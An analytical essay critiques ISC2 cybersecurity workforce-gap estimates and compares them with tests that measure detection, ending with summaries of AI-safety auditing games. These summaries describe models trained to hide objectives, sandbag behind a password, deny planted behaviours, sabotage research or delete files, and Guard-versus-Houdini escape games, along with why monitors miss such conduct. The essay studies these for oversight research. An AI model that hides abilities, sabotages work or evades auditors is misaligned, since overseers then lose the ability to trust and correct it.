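Nobody keeps a world register of security staff, so ISC2 had to estimate the existing workforce before it could estimate the shortage. *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024) describes the method in an appendix. ISC2 started with the United States, where official statistics are good. It asked security staff how many security workers their organisations employed, combined the answers with government counts of businesses of each size, and drew on outside estimates and its own earlier figures. Most other countries had no reliable outside estimate, so ISC2 derived their numbers from the American baseline. The result was 5,468,173 workers, a far more precise figure than this method can support.

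The gap then followed from a short formula:

workforce gap = (jobs wanted over the next 12 months − current workers) − (workers entering − workers leaving)

Suppose a country has 1,000 security workers and its employers want 1,700 a year from now. If 100 people enter the field during the year and 40 leave it, the gap is (1,700 − 1,000) − (100 − 40) = 640. This result depends almost entirely on the 1,700, which is a matter of opinion. ISC2 based its equivalent figure on how many staff respondents thought their organisations needed to be properly secure, and nobody checked whether the extra staff would stop any attacks.

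The two totals also cover different countries. ISC2 left China and India out of the workforce total because it lacked reliable data on them, but included them in the gap. ISC2's *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) nevertheless gives 10.2 million, the sum of the two, as the total workforce needed. Readers who concluded from these figures that the world had about half the security staff it needed were combining totals for different sets of countries.

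The workforce figure is a headcount, and many of the people in it do other jobs too. Only 19 per cent of ISC2's 15,852 respondents in 2024 spent their whole working week on security, while 34 per cent spent less than half of it. Using the midpoint of each band in the survey, we estimate that the average respondent spent about 63 per cent of the week on security. If respondents were typical of the workforce, the 5.5 million people would equal about 3.4 million full-time workers. The survey had also become more inclusive. In 2021 every respondent spent at least a quarter of their time on security, but in 2024 about one in seven spent less.

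### Needs, vacancies and budgets

ISC2's gap counted the additional people organisations said they required, whether or not anyone had the money to pay them. ISC2 stated that it was not an estimate of job openings. The gap could therefore grow by 19 per cent in 2024 while the workforce grew by 0.1 per cent, a quarter of respondents reported layoffs and 37 per cent reported budget cuts. Layoffs can also increase the gap. A bank that wants ten security staff and employs eight has a gap of two. If it dismisses three, the gap becomes five, even though the bank is no longer willing to pay for eight. Security Management's *Mind the Gaps* noted that LinkedIn's data showed new cybersecurity postings falling in the United States, Singapore and France in 2024.

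The difference between needs and vacancies is large. NCSES's *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024), which a contractor wrote for a statistics centre inside the US National Science Foundation, found between 14,000 and 55,000 open cybersecurity jobs on commercial websites, depending on the site and the search terms. ISC2's estimate of the US workforce gap in 2023 was 480,000, at least eight times as many. Even the NCSES report, which was meant to sort out these definitions, listed the 480,000 in a table under the heading "Unfilled positions", so a student choosing a career could easily mistake it for a count of vacancies too.

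NCSES also tried to count the existing American workforce and got a range of 164,000 to 3,492,000. The low end covers one official occupation, information security analysts, and the high end covers nine occupations whose members may do some security work. This 21-fold difference comes mostly from the definition. The number of new graduates also depends on the definition, with about 25,000 degrees and certificates in computer security in 2022 but nearly 259,000 in all the subjects that can lead to a security job. NCSES thought this growing supply might be evidence that the country has enough new workers and that something else, such as unclear routes into the profession, keeps them out of jobs.

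Counts of job advertisements have problems too. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), from a recruitment firm, counted 235,786 American postings in the first nine months of 2026, down 26.4 per cent from 320,210 a year earlier. Coker (2026), in *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*, reported a particularly big drop for leadership posts. These totals are much bigger than the NCSES count, but they include every posting over nine months, while NCSES counted the jobs open at one time. CyberSN's 2026 total averages about 26,000 a month, which is compatible with the NCSES count if a typical advertisement stays up for a month or two. Some advertisements are also for jobs that don't exist. In *ISC2 Workforce Gap Metric Infuriates Cybersecurity Pros*, Bradbury (2024) reported a former security chief's account of recruiters who said they posted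 such jobs to keep a company in applicants' minds.

The British government calculates the gap differently and gets a far smaller figure. *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2024* (2024), from the technology department DSIT, estimated that the country needed about 11,600 new security workers a year and that about 8,100 had entered in 2023, a shortfall of 3,500. *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) put the next shortfall at 3,800, under 3 per cent of a workforce of 143,000, whereas ISC2's global gap was 87 per cent of its estimate of the global workforce. Part of the difference arises because the British figure covers a single year, and DSIT warned that unmet demand builds up. But the shortfalls from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 reports add up to only about 18,400 people, or 13 per cent of the workforce. Most of the remaining difference probably arises because ISC2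 relies on what staff would like their employers to have.

Even a single employer can fail to count its own workforce. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, asked 23 agencies for the size and cost of their cyber workforce. They reported at least 63,934 federal employees costing $9.3 billion a year and 4,151 contractors costing $5.2 billion. That works out to about $145,000 per employee and $1.25 million per contractor. No agency pays the average contractor that much, so the agencies evidently knew what they spent on contractors but not how many they had. GAO called the figures incomplete and unreliable, and found that 17 of the 23 agencies had no standard way to decide who counted as a cyber employee. The government had launched a dashboard in 2023 to show its whole cyber workforce, but GAO's *Evidence-Based Decision Needed for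 the Future of OPM’s Dashboard* (2026) found that five of six selected agencies didn't use it.

### Who benefits from a shortage

The 2024 figure angered people who were looking for work. Ira Winkler, a security executive and early ISC2 member whom Bradbury interviewed, accused the organisation of "pushing a false narrative of a plentiful job market" while colleagues who had lost their jobs searched for six months to a year or more. Jonathan Care, an industry analyst, questioned ISC2's motive. He thought the figure led people to infer that the shortage would disappear if more of them held an ISC2 certificate.

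ISC2 has a financial interest in the workforce growing, because it charges for examinations and membership. ISC2 (2025) counts more than 265,000 certified members and associates. In its 2024 study, ISC2 reported a gap of 4.8 million and said that 65 per cent of respondents regarded certifications as the best way to prove knowledge. When asked why ISC2 didn't also report the number of available jobs, its head of corporate affairs answered that other organisations did that and that ISC2 was trying to "keep the conversation on growth". That aim is reasonable for a professional body, but it is a poor reason to trust ISC2's estimate of how many more workers the world needs.

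Having an interest in a number doesn't make it wrong, though. Bradbury also quotes a security manager at a large e-commerce company who thought both sides were right. His company found that it was short of staff every time it measured, but it had neither the money nor the intention to hire. The 4.8 million figure reflected a need that was real to the people doing the work, but it didn't measure whether their employers agreed.

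A year earlier, Schneier (2023) had raised a different objection in *On the Cybersecurity Jobs Shortage*. He wrote that the widely repeated figure of 3.5 million vacancies had never made sense to him, and quoted an explanation by Ben Rothke, another security professional. Rothke saw a shortage of people who can write code, understand technical security architecture or hunt for intruders, but not of generalists, middle managers or advisers. He doubted that a six-month course could give a beginner those technical skills. A single total for the field combines one group's surplus with the other's shortage. AI safety may have a similar imbalance, given Coefficient Giving's shortage of grantmakers.

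By 2025, there were several conflicting estimates of the cybersecurity workforce shortage. Ross (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs*, lists figures of 2.8, 3.5, 4 and 4.8 million and concludes that no one knows the exact number.

### From headcount to skills

ISC2's next study, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (December 2025), gave no estimate of the workforce gap. It drew on a record 16,029 respondents and explained the omission by saying that participants in the 2024 and 2025 surveys had put the need for critical skills above the need for more people. That can't be the whole explanation, because 64 per cent of respondents in 2024 already thought that skills gaps could do more harm than staff shortages, yet ISC2 still published a gap estimate that year. The dispute over the 4.8 million figure probably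 played a part, though ISC2 doesn't mention it.

The new headline figures were about skills. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents reported critical or significant skill needs in their teams, up from 44 per cent, and 95 per cent reported at least one skill need. They mentioned AI most often (41 per cent), followed by cloud security (36 per cent). Staffing had improved slightly. The share who said they had the right number of people rose from 30 to 34 per cent, and another 4 per cent said they had too many, so about 62 per cent were still short-staffed.

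ISC2 also reported that 88 per cent of respondents had experienced at least one significant consequence of a skills shortage, and 69 per cent more than one. The most common consequence was oversights in processes and procedures (26 per cent). Others included badly configured systems, but also a lack of time to train staff and an inability to take advantage of new technology. Infosecurity Magazine's *Skills Shortages Trump Headcount as Critical Cyber Challenge* (2025) described the 88 per cent as organisations that had suffered a significant cybersecurity incident, which is a much stronger claim than ISC2 made.

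A second survey series, from the SANS Institute, had similar results. SANS sells security training, and its affiliate GIAC sells certifications. In its 2025 survey of nearly 3,400 managers, 52 per cent considered a lack of people with the right skills a bigger problem than the number of people (SANS, 2025). *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (SANS, 2026) reported that 60 per cent of 947 respondents chose skills and 40 per cent chose headcount. The institute's head of research told the industry to "stop counting open positions" and invest in the skills of existing staff.

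The 2025 result is close to an even split, and the change since then may be smaller than it looks. SANS describes the 2025 choice as between "not having the right staff" and "not enough staff". The chart of the 2026 results labels the options as having a gap in skills and being "unable to hire enough people". A manager with a frozen budget might agree that the team is too small but wouldn't describe the problem as an inability to hire. If respondents saw the wording in the chart, part of the rise from 52 to 60 per cent could come from the change in wording.

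The survey also asks respondents to choose between a shortage of staff and a shortage of skills, which are hard to separate. When SANS asked what kept organisations from training people, 60 per cent named lack of time because of workload. A team of six doing the work of nine has a skills gap partly because it can't spare anyone for training, and hiring three more people would help to close it. ISC2's respondents seem to have understood this. In the same study that dropped the estimate of the workforce gap, 72 per cent agreed that cutting security staff significantly raises the risk of a breach.

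The move to skills didn't remove the conflict of interest. An organisation that sells training and certificates can profit from a skills gap at least as easily as from a headcount gap, and in 2026 SANS recommended certification to prove what a team can do. ISC2 doesn't appear to have published a 2026 edition of its workforce study by early December, although the 2025 edition didn't come out until 4 December.

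All these percentages are based on opinions about skill. Neither survey tested anyone on a task such as finding an intruder or repairing a server. ISC2 came closest to measuring results in 2024, when it asked about material breaches. Of the nearly 7,500 participants willing to answer, 17 per cent said their organisation had had one in the past year, compared with 22 per cent of those whose organisations had skills gaps. ISC2 also reported that organisations with critical or significant gaps were almost twice as likely to have had a breach as those with none.

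That is suggestive, but the cause could run the other way, since people whose company has just had a break-in have good reason to conclude that it lacked skills. In addition, more than half of the sample didn't answer. A very weak team may also report no breaches because it didn't notice them, which would hide part of the effect.

### Exams, attacks and inspections

Employers who want better evidence than opinion mostly test individuals. In the 2026 SANS survey, 64 per cent checked skills through certifications and 49 per cent through assessments when hiring. Only 31 per cent used hacking contests or cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where staff practise against staged attacks. A certificate shows only that somebody once passed an examination. Whether their present team would notice and stop an attack on a Sunday night also depends on who is on duty, which alarms they have and whether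 anyone has authority to disconnect a system.

Armed forces have the same difficulty when they count whole units. The US military's Cyber Mission Force consists of teams that defend its networks and attack those of adversaries. By May 2018, all 133 teams had reached "full operational capability". In March 2019, GAO reported that by November 2018 many of them no longer had enough trained people to meet the military's own readiness standards. The number of teams hadn't changed, but the label meant only that each team had once reached that milestone, and people had since moved on.

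GAO's finding also rests on a count, though a more careful one of trained people in their posts, so it doesn't show that testing is better than counting. It does show that a capability rating becomes outdated and therefore needs a date. GAO's comparison doesn't address whether the fully staffed teams could have stopped a capable attacker.

Banks have gone further. Under CBEST, which the Bank of England introduced in 2014, specialists first study which criminals or states are likely to attack a particular bank and how they work. A red team then copies those methods against the bank's live systems. Only a small group inside the bank knows about the test, so it shows how the defenders respond on an ordinary day as well as what they are able to do. The European Central Bank introduced a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The Bank of England's published summaries of CBEST results describe weak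 passwords, excessive access rights, badly configured systems and attacks that monitoring failed to detect. Even a bank with 500 security staff can have all of these weaknesses, and counting its staff would not reveal them.

This kind of test covers only the routes the red team tried. Banks also keep the details confidential for good reasons, so there is no public detection rate for ranking the banks or judging whether the sector is improving.

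The tests need few people, but those people must be experienced. European Union rules now require important financial firms to undergo such tests, normally every three years. The rules call for an external red team with a manager who has at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The active phase must last at least twelve weeks, so three people working full time would spend 36 person-weeks on it. That excludes the people who gather intelligence on likely attackers, the bank's own control group and the supervisors. One such team could run about four tests a year, so a country with 120 firms to test every three years would need ten teams, or thirty people. Thirty is tiny beside the gap of 4.8 million, but these people would come from the scarcest part of the workforce. SANS found that 38 per cent of organisations took more than a year to fill a post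 requiring fifteen years' experience, while only 4 per cent found beginners the hardest to recruit.

The Pentagon needs checks on a much larger scale. Its contractors hold sensitive military information, and for years most of them only had to declare that they met its security requirements. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently put the required protections in place. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme therefore makes many of them pass an outside assessment of 110 requirements instead of relying on their own declarations. This is a weaker test than CBEST, because assessors check whether protections exist but do not attack them.

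In its 2024 rule for CMMC, the Pentagon expected about 76,600 companies to need an outside assessment eventually. Certificates last three years, so the programme would need about 25,500 assessments a year once fully running. The rule requires at least two certified assessors on each team and a separate quality reviewer. If a pair could complete 25 assessments a year (an assumption, and perhaps a generous one), the programme would need about 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 assessors, plus the reviewers. A shortage of assessors would delay certificates even for contractors with good security. The programme also changes the workforce it assesses. Of the organisations SANS surveyed in 2026, 29 per cent said CMMC had affected their hiring.

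CBEST examines a few dozen important institutions in depth, while CMMC covers tens of thousands in much less detail. Both are limited by the number of qualified people. Headcount therefore still matters after a move to testing, but the question becomes how many assessors a given programme of tests requires. That can be answered, unlike the vaguer question of how many security workers the world should have.

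### Flaws found and flaws fixed

During 2026 AI models became very good at one part of security work, finding vulnerabilities, which are the mistakes in software that let an attacker in. *Clubic*'s November article *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported that the number of recorded vulnerabilities had passed 100,000 by the middle of that month, more than twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Measured by discoveries, the world's security capacity at least doubled that year, while American employers advertised a quarter fewer security jobs.

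Finding a software flaw protects people only once someone fixes it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4 per cent of the total were marked as fixed.

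The percentage understates the work of both the finders and the fixers, because some reports were presumably recent and a maintainer may repair a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. Still, the backlog is more than twenty times the number of completed repairs, and late updates are unlikely to explain most of the backlog.

After a flaw is reported, someone has to confirm that it is real, someone has to write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else, and users have to install it. The slowest step limits the whole process. Suppose an AI system reports 500 real flaws a week to a group of projects whose maintainers can confirm 60 and repair 20. Doubling the reports to 1,000 would still leave 20 repairs a week and make the backlog grow faster, while three more maintainers might raise repairs to 30. This arrangement would score very well on detection rate, and also on headcount if the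 count combined the people who find flaws with the people who fix them.

The slow step differs from place to place. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any full year before 2026, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* in *Krebs on Security*. Microsoft owns its code and pays people to repair it, whereas volunteers maintain many widely used programs in their spare time. Some flaws also matter more than others. VulnCheck found that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent, so a maintainer who can fix only 20 a week may do well by choosing the ones most likely to be exploited. That takes judgement, one of the things the surveys found to be in short supply.

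### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

AI safety has a similar sequence of steps. An auditor who discovers that a model behaves deceptively must convince the company, which must then work out the cause, change the model, test it again and perhaps postpone a release. A company could double its red team and gain nothing if the same four engineers must investigate every finding. Anyone assessing its capacity would want to know how long findings wait at each step and how many the company closes without acting on them.

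AI safety also has cybersecurity's problem with definitions. Estimates of the field's size vary by a factor of two or more, depending on who counts as a member, and the NCSES range suggests that the problem will persist as the field grows and official statisticians take an interest. ISC2's experience is also a warning to anyone who wants to publish an estimate of the AI safety workforce gap. They would have to ask safety researchers how many colleagues they need, and organisations that train safety researchers or fund their training would be among those most interested in the answer.

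But a workforce gap would make even less sense as a measure in AI safety. Every hospital, bank and town council needs somebody to look after its own systems, so adding up how many people each one lacks at least gives a meaningful total. Safety research doesn't divide that way, because one group's method for detecting deception can serve every company that builds models, and a hundred groups without such a method may make AI no safer than ten would. The comparison works better for routine checking, where the work grows with the number of models and agents to examine.

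Security testers also get clearer results than AI auditors do. A red team knows whether it got into the payment system, and a maintainer can rerun the attack after the repair to see whether it still works. An AI auditor may see bad behaviour without knowing what produced it. If the behaviour stops after more training, the model may have lost the tendency or may only have learned when to hide it. CBEST depends on keeping the test secret from the defenders. AI testers must also keep it secret from the model, which is harder when the model can check its surroundings for signs of a test.

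The ledger also rests on the assumption that a fix exists and someone just needs time to write it. That is true of most software flaws, and more maintainers would shorten the queue. But some faults in AI models have no reliable fix yet, so the slowest step is research, which more auditors would not speed up.

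## Experiments that test what overseers can detect

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with an AI model, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed a problem. Researchers therefore plant known problems and check whether auditors find them. In an auditing game, a red team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and a blue team that knows nothing about the training tries to work out what is wrong. A referee then compares the blue team's report with what the red team did.

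A good auditing game includes some sound models as well as models with planted problems. The referee records both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound models that the auditor wrongly flags), because an auditor who flagged every model would find every planted problem without distinguishing flawed models from sound ones.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential early auditing game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores from its reward model, the automated grader that scores answers during training, even when this made its answers worse. For example, it recommended bottled water too often. They also trained it to keep this objective secret. Four teams investigated the model, and three identified the objective.

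The three successful teams could inspect the model's weights and search its training data. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, like the imaginary Harbour team. Four teams are too few to show that access decided the result. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, it would have been the restricted team a quarter of the time. The underlying success rate is also very uncertain, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for three successes in four attempts runs from 19 to 99 per cent.

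A better experiment would give the same auditors different tools, but people can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* solved this problem by using AI agents as auditors, since every agent can start again from the same state. An agent with a full set of tools found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity and searching its training data were essential. This is better evidence that access matters than the human game, although Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, which may have inflated the results.

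A single agent tended to stick with an early idea, but the success rate rose to 42 per cent when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. For comparison, four independent attempts with a 13 per cent chance each would include at least one success 43 per cent of the time. Extra auditors, human or artificial, help most when they don't all pursue the same wrong idea.

### Models that hide their abilities

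A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities. This matters because companies and governments use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research group FAR.AI. The red team produced two models that sandbagged and three that did not. The sandbagging models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that the models still had the ability.

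In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Taylor and Bloom point out that the Marks game couldn't measure false alarms because it had no sound models. The institute's red team made false alarms likely by training one sound model to overuse double negatives and another to switch languages in the middle of its reasoning. These habits looked suspicious but had nothing to do with sandbagging.

The blue team, three or four people, first had 160 person-hours to read test transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. After each phase they stated how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

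| Model | What it really did | Blue team's estimate, phase 1 | Blue team's estimate, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have given two or three correct answers on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the worse of the two sandbaggers. The second score depends on the threshold the referee chose. The team gave Oak and Maple the same estimate, 49 per cent, which counted as an error for Oak and a success for Maple.

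With access to training, the blue team exposed Cedar by showing it one correct answer to a test question, after which its scores rose sharply. The same people had recommended Cedar for deployment in the first phase, so their earlier mistake wasn't due to a lack of ability. But they ran out of time before training any model on the hacking challenges or training Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would probably have exposed Oak and cleared Yew. Their analysis is weaker evidence than a blind test, but it suggests that one or two more people with the same access could have raised the score from two to four.

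According to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the two teams tried ten detection methods, some of them only after the game. The methods fall into three groups:

- Black-box methods use only what the model writes. They had very little success, because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model closely.
- White-box methods examine the model's activations. Linear probes, which are simple programs trained to recognise signs of deception in those activations, gave the right signal on Cedar. They also reacted to double negatives in a sound model, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.
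- Training-based methods teach the model to do well on the test. One correct example from the same test restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved sound models too.

Sandbagging was therefore easier to remove than to prove. An evaluator who only needs to know how capable a model is can train it on an example before measuring it. The AI Security Institute still considers detection important, because a model that hides its abilities may deceive people in other ways. It adds that outside evaluators often lack the access that the more promising methods require.

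### Automated auditors

Two games in 2026 gave AI agents a larger part in the audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model to deny it, with one model for each combination, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. In each attempt, an AI agent investigated one model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts on every model with each set of tools, or 896 attempts per set, more than any group of human auditors could make.

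The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best set of tools. With these tools, a second AI model wrote many different openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The tools did not require access to the model's internals.

Tools that did read or alter the internals were less useful than in the Marks game. Some helped on the easier models, but one cut the agent's success rate to 22.3 per cent. That tool adjusted the activations to make the model more honest, but the model then often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

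The agent also didn't use some of its tools. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it plain-text completion without the second model to write the openings, it didn't use the tool at all in two-thirds of its attempts. Access to a tool helps little if the auditor doesn't know how to use it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, so stronger agents may make better use of the same tools.

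In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested one human researcher working with an automated auditor. The researcher had to classify five versions of Anthropic's Claude, three trained to sabotage the company's work and two without that training. The automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. The researcher read a selection of them and classified all five models correctly within two hours. Tossing a coin for each model would give the right answer for all five once in 32 tries, on average.

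Without the researcher, the automated auditor would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It scored nearly all the incriminating conversations correctly but lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of results. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. He also does this job in Anthropic's real audits, so the result depends partly on one experienced person.

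The saboteurs were easy targets, however, because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained them to hide what they were doing. One deleted files, and another described its secret goal in its written reasoning. The researchers warn that a model would be much harder to catch if its sabotage looked like honest mistakes or if it recognised the audit as a test.

### Sabotaged research

The hardest of these tests concerned research instead of models. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked one human researcher to play an untrustworthy AI. The researcher investigated ten new AI safety questions honestly, then went through the same questions again, trying to reach a wrong conclusion without anyone noticing. This produced ten honest projects and twelve sabotaged ones.

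Twenty-five people with varying experience did 104 audits, each of one project, and spent up to 90 minutes on each. They had the final report, the code, a log of file changes and commands, AI assistants, two audits already written by an AI model, and as much computing power as they wanted. They knew that each project had a 50 per cent chance of being sabotaged. At the end they estimated how likely sabotage was and suggested up to five specific flaws.

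Shenoy and colleagues summarised the auditors' suspicions with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged project ended with more suspicion than a randomly chosen audit of an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The auditors scored 0.59, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than chance.

AUROC can be calculated without deciding how much suspicion should count as an alarm, but a company using such audits would have to set a threshold. If it investigated every project that an auditor thought at least 54 per cent likely to be sabotaged, it would catch 51 per cent of the sabotaged projects but also investigate 31 per cent of the honest ones. If it lowered the threshold to 30 per cent, it would catch 82 per cent of the sabotaged projects but investigate 73 per cent of the honest ones.

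These rates would be much less useful in a company where sabotage is rare. The share of alarms that are real is

(s × d) / (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

where s is the share of projects that somebody has sabotaged, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Suppose a company audits 10,000 projects and 1 per cent of them are sabotaged. At the 54 per cent threshold, it would catch 51 of the 100 sabotaged projects and wrongly flag 3,069 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 1.6 per cent of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 31 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

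The auditors had even more trouble saying what was wrong. The saboteur had planted 33 flaws, and auditors fully identified only 17 per cent of those they had a chance to find. For 16 of the flaws, no auditor gave even a partial diagnosis. In one project, four of the five auditors fully diagnosed the same serious flaw and the fifth diagnosed part of it, yet none of them noticed the other two serious flaws. Auditors may stop looking once they find one real problem.

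Chan and colleagues suggest that automation could make research easier to oversee because AI systems leave detailed logs of their work. The auditors in this experiment had similar logs and still missed most of the sabotage. The comparison is inexact because the saboteur was human and left no record of private thoughts, while an AI system's written reasoning might reveal the sabotage.

More auditors found more flaws. With half credit for a partial diagnosis, a single human audit scored 21.9 per cent on average. Taking the better answer from two audits raised this to 33.9 per cent, and combining all three to six audits of each project raised it to 47.0 per cent. If all the flaws had been equally hard and the auditors had worked independently, two audits would have scored about 39 per cent. The shortfall suggests that some flaws were hard for everyone, in which case adding similar auditors would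 bring diminishing returns. The combined scores also assume that someone always picks the right diagnosis when audits conflict.

AI auditors probably did slightly better than individual people, even though the AIs couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37.1 per cent on the same scale and GPT-6 Astra 32.6 per cent, but the samples are too small to exclude a tie. Two audits by Fable 5.1 together scored 45.5 per cent, nearly as much as all the human audits combined. Thirteen of the 33 flaws were never fully identified by any human or AI auditor.

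Shenoy and colleagues think that people with more experience of AI safety research might do significantly better. This is worth testing because it would show how much expertise helps when access and time are the same.

### Sixty out of sixty

A perfect score leaves more doubt than it seems to. Suppose a company plants 60 separate flaws in its models and its auditors find all 60. Their true miss rate, the share of such flaws that they would overlook in the long run, could still be above zero. If it is m, the chance of finding 60 in a row is

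(1 − m)⁶⁰

Auditors who miss 5 per cent of flaws would still have a 4.6 per cent chance of a perfect score. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives m = 4.9 per cent, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper bound after n successes and no failures at about 3/n, which here is 3/60, or 5 per cent.

If the company's models contain 1,000 real flaws of the same kind, a 5 per cent miss rate would leave 50 undiscovered. To bring the upper bound down to 1 per cent, the auditors would have to find all of 300 planted flaws, and to bring it down to 0.1 per cent, all of 3,000. AI agents can make that many attempts, but a red team would still have to invent the flaws.

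The flaws also have to be independent. If the 60 consisted of 20 slight variations on each of three ideas, auditors who understood one variation would probably find the other 19. The company would have tested only about three problems, and the upper bound after three successes is 63 per cent. Most importantly, the bound applies only to flaws like those the company planted, so 60 successes with backdoors in code would be almost no evidence that the auditors could detect sandbagging.

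An imperfect score has a similar margin of error. If the imaginary Mill team finds 14 of 20 flaws, the 95 per cent interval for its detection rate is 46 to 88 per cent. Taylor and Bloom decline to estimate a detection rate from the institute's game because it involved one blue team and ten models, counting the practice round.

### When the overseen system is more capable

Every detection rate also depends on who is hiding the problem. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's chances of success change as the system it watches becomes more capable. They had AI models play four games against each other. One side, the Guard, tries to keep control, and the other, Houdini, tries to escape or deceive it. Each model received separate scores as Guard and as Houdini, calculated like chess players' Elo ratings.

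A Guard with rating G beats a Houdini with rating H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard rated equal to its opponent wins 50 per cent of the time. That falls to 24 per cent when the Guard is 200 points behind, 9 per cent at 400 points and 1 per cent at 800.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings, which measure skill at one game, with each model's general ability rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model can play, then rise in a straight line, then flatten again once it plays perfectly, as happens in noughts and crosses. The slope of the rising part shows how much skill at the game increases with each extra point of general ability. Oversight gets easier as models improve if the Guard's slope is steeper than Houdini's, and harder if it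 is shallower.

| Game | What the Guard must do | Steeper slope | Estimated success when Houdini is 400 general points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy among six players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guard | 9.4% |

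The percentages are for nested oversight, a plan in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the plan's probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. Each percentage assumes the best number of steps for that game.

In a hypothetical game that favours Guards by 400 points, both sides gain one game point for each point of general ability. A Houdini that is 400 general points more capable cancels the advantage, which leaves the Guard a 50 per cent chance of winning. With an intermediate model halfway between them, the Guard has a 200-point advantage at each of two steps. It wins each step 76 per cent of the time, and wins both 58 per cent of the time (0.76 × 0.76). A third step lowers this slightly, to 56 per cent. In a game that doesn't favour the Guard, adding an intermediate model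 reduces the chance of success from 9 to 6 per cent.

The 51.7 per cent for Debate is only slightly above the 50 per cent a judge would get by picking a side at random. In the other three games random play almost never wins, so rates of around 10 per cent reflect some skill. The Backdoor Code result may be less worrying than the slopes suggest. More capable models were better at writing backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors fooled the Guard no more often than weaker models' did.

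It would be unwise to apply the exact percentages to a real company, because they come from simple games between models that are old by the standards of late 2026, and Engels and colleagues extrapolated from straight lines through scattered points. The more useful result is that an overseer's success depends on its ability relative to that of the system it watches. An audit team that keeps the same size and skill can therefore become less effective each time its company releases a better model. The formula contains no term for the number of overseers, although combining several audits, as Shenoy and colleagues did, might partly make up for a gap in ability.

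### The case for testing and its limits

A test can reveal a capable team's mistakes that a count of staff, publications or years of experience would miss. The institute's blue team was made up of sandbagging researchers, and after 160 person-hours they confidently recommended the wrong model.

Tests can also help a company or funder decide what to buy. The sandbagging game supports paying for training access, and then for enough staff hours to use it. Treutlein and colleagues' result supports keeping an experienced person to read the worst conversations. The sandbagging game took 240 person-hours of the blue team's time, about six weeks' work for one person. The red team's hours were additional, but the total is still small for an institute with dozens of technical staff.

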